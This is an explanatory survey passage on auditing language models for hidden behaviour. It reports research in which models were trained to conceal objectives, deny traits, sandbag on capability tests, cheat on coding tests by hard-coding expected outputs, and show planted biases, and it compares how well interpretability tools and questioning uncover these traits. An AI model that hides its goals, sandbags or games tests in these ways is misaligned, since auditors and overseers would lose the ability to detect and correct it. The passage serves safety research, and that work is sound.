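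*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that ordinary probes, like SAEs, can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example, the training data paired concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. SAEs failed to recover the new pair even when the researchers gave them the right answers in training. Sparse coding, an older method that searches separately for the best small set of features for each input, succeeded. But a monitor that runs a search for every input would lose some of the speed that makes probes attractive.

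## Do interpretability tools help auditors find hidden behaviour?

A probe tests for something a developer has already labelled, such as harmful requests, but an auditor often has no label to start from. A model might flatter its users, favour one country in policy debates or cheat on programming tests, and the auditor has to find out which of these it does, if any.

Researchers test tools for this job with auditing games. They train a language model to have some trait and usually also train it to deny the trait when asked. An auditor who doesn't know the trait, either a person or an AI agent, then investigates the model and tries to name it. The value of a tool is

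success rate with the tool − success rate without it,

at equal effort.

### Games with human teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four human teams a model trained to hide its objective, which was to please the reward model, a program that grades answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. The exercise involved several techniques, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the teams' success to inspecting active features. But with only four teams and several techniques, the exercise can't show how often auditors would have succeeded without SAEs.

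*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors tried to identify models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access was not enough to identify them. SAEs and probes looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging, so this is weak evidence that the tools would have helped the auditors win. The game also involved only one team and ten models.

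Researchers can measure how often AI agents succeed at an auditing game by running them on it repeatedly from scratch, whereas people can't replay a game once they know the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversation transcripts that displayed it, and half from invented documents that described it. All of them then learned not to confess, some only by imitating evasive answers and others also by being penalised for confessing.

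The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each audit 16 times.

Three of the tools change how the auditor questions the model. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply, user sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text outside the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes varied prompts and returns all the results to the agent.

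| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. However, much of text completion's lead comes from how the researchers made the models. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. A model that has read thousands of documents about its own bad behaviour may write something similar when given raw text to continue. A model whose flaw arose by accident probably wouldn't have been trained on documents describing that flaw.

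The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one, which indicates what words the model is likely to produce. The tools' average effect also depended on training.

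| What the model learned from | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Less than 1 point (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Penalties as well | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Penalties as well | −3.8 points |

Anthropic says that white-box tools help "primarily on easier targets". The four groups are equal in size, so the average effect across all 56 models was close to zero. Honesty steering lowered that average considerably, so the other four tools must have gained about three points on average, far less than the 22.5 points from scaffolded text completion.

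White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion each raised it to 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, but scaffolded user sampling exposed the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 audits. When the model had to write the user's message, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic.

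### Why good evidence may not help an agent

Some tools produced accurate evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two thirds of the audits that offered text completion. In other cases, the tool distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

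Agents also failed to draw conclusions from good clues. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong hint, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Agents could also misinterpret evidence in plain text. Summaries of conversations with another model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

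A more capable agent might do better. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that models should struggle to hide deception from an agent that can use many tools well. It also lists getting exceptional gains from these tools as an open challenge. Results from Haiku 4.5, now an old model, aren't enough to determine how much of the gap is due to the agent.

### Better tools or better questions?

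Scaffolding raised success by improving the questions, so any other tool can look valuable when the interviewer asks poor ones. If a white-box tool reveals a secret that the right question would also have revealed, the apparent benefit of interpretability in the game comes from making up for bad questioning.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compared the two approaches on three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One model gave hints about a word such as "gold" but never said it. Another followed instructions written in a simple code but refused to decode them. A third assumed the user's gender in its answers but denied knowing it. A smaller model had to guess each secret.

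Both SAEs and the logit lens generally helped on ordinary conversations. The same readings from the original model, before it had learned a secret, mostly didn't help, so the tools were detecting something the model had learned. But when the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender, well ahead of the white-box tools. Almost nothing worked on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain no trace of it.

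*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for the quality of questioning by varying what the model reveals about itself. The team trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third a false one, and the rest learned no explanation. The auditor saw ten decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 more.

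Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. Y is the model's decision on a new input X. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible auditor, then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

I is the information about Y that the auditor gains from the tool. To raise the best possible accuracy by 5 percentage points, a tool must provide at least 0.005 nats (2 × 0.05²) of this information. If the explanation already gives the complete rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

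The table shows the share of decisions predicted correctly. The margins of error are about two points.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
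| No language model: a search for matching decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. Gradients and relevance patching, a related way of scoring each input, were the best tools when the explanations were false or missing. Their advantage was larger when the auditor had less evidence. With only three decisions to examine, relevance patching was about ten points better than no tool.

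The last row weakens the case for white-box access, however. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions, without reading any activations, came within about three points of relevance patching in every column and nearly matched it when explanations were false. The program had an advantage because it searched only for trees and the rule was a tree. Still, some of the tools' benefit could have come from better reasoning about the same examples.

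Gradients worked because they reflect how much each input matters to the decision, whereas the logit lens mostly showed which inputs the model had read. Whether an input was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores but only about 2% of the variation in logit-lens scores. SAE scores distinguished inputs in the rule from other inputs no better than chance.

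In its main comparison, *Pando* gave the auditor either an explanation or a white-box tool, but not both, so it doesn't show what a tool adds to a truthful explanation.

### Test models can be too easy or too strange

Training a model on one narrow trait tends to leave traces that a naturally trained model wouldn't have. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their secret-word models without mixing in ordinary chat, and found that this made white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the word.

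Szablewski and colleagues studied the effect of training methods more systematically, using 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles named the quirk 41.1% of the time. The researchers then had fresh models learn the quirks only from the first models' answers. These students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the oracles named the quirk only 16.3% of the time, and 5.6% when the teacher had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

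A model that behaves the same way can therefore be several times harder to interpret. But mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the test harder. In eight comparisons with oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The strongest results required comparing each model with a version without the quirk, which an auditor of a real model may not have.

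Training can also damage a test model in ways that hide its trait. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned no explanation. These models had been trained to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and many had become worse at ordinary conversation. The researchers retrained them with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to reveal about its rule. This is only a correlation, but *Pando* may have underestimated the logit lens. It may also have underestimated questioning, because a model that can no longer explain anything can't respond to a good question.

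Wang and colleagues also audited 163 models with planted medical biases. One bias was recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and another was choosing aggressive treatment for young patients. The auditing agent had 15 turns, and using a white-box tool took up two of them, leaving fewer for conversation. All three white-box tools made audits of the racial bias more successful, but steering made audits of the age bias less successful. Audits by conversation alone worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

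### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses no planted traits. Its agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users and edits the prompt to investigate the cause. For example, a user showed Google's Gemma-3-27B a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma's answer gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the mistake.

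The researchers turned such experiments into a test for interpretability tools. A predictor reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the chance that the edit will substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. Some predictors can also use a tool that reads Gemma's activations. One such tool, a natural-language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary sentences. The table gives the predictors' AUROC on 1,294 proposed edits.

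| What the predictor used | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. These predictors are far more capable than the agent in *AuditBench*, so the agent's weakness can't fully explain the tool-to-agent gap. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

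The descriptions did affect the predictors' answers. Those from the natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

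This may explain why the same tools work better on planted traits. A model trained to keep the secret word "gold" may have gold-related activations in a conversation about something else, and an auditor can spot the concept that doesn't belong. In the randomNum case, no concept stands out because the names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know what they do.

Supporters of these tools often say they are best at suggesting hypotheses, which people can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the researchers knew the answers when they wrote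 the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to predict the result of this test, because anyone who can query the model can run the edit and see what happens. Developers most want interpretability where no such experiment exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it internally classified the situation as a test. The negative result is some evidence that the tools would fail in those cases too, but it doesn't rule out success. It also covers only tools that read activations. The test excluded steering the model because that would have come close to running the experiment itself.

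### What does a finding cost?

In *AuditBench*, dividing the agent's 25,000 tokens per audit by the success rate gives about 70,000 tokens per successful audit with chat alone, 43,000 with scaffolded text completion and 112,000 with honesty steering. These figures leave out the helper model's work and the computation behind the white-box tools, so only the agent's effort was equal across the methods. An auditor also can't count on succeeding by repeating the audit, because the agent rarely found some of the behaviours and a real auditor wouldn't know which of the ten guesses was right.

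Prompt experiments are cheap. An investigation by Karvonen's agent cost about $1.90 at Opus prices, excluding the cost of running the model under study. About half of this went to the experiments and most of the rest to checking the conclusion. A cheaper investigator produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price. Zhong and colleagues spent about $600 trying to improve the white-box tools. Their coding agent tried 78 versions of an auditor for *Pando* over 25.5 hours, and the best was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching.

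The time needed to check an auditor's reports may matter more than the audit itself. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw, such as underestimating the risk for a certain group, in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. GPT-6 Astra could only send the models data on invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

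It also reported many other problems, about 11 per audit that a program could check. Sixty percent of these failed the check. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't there at all. If a person spent five minutes on each report, checking would take nearly an hour per audit, more than three times as long as the audit itself.

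A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for, and the language model didn't have that information. They also let GPT-6 Astra read the weights of two of the unaltered neural networks. Its descriptions then captured 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only query them.
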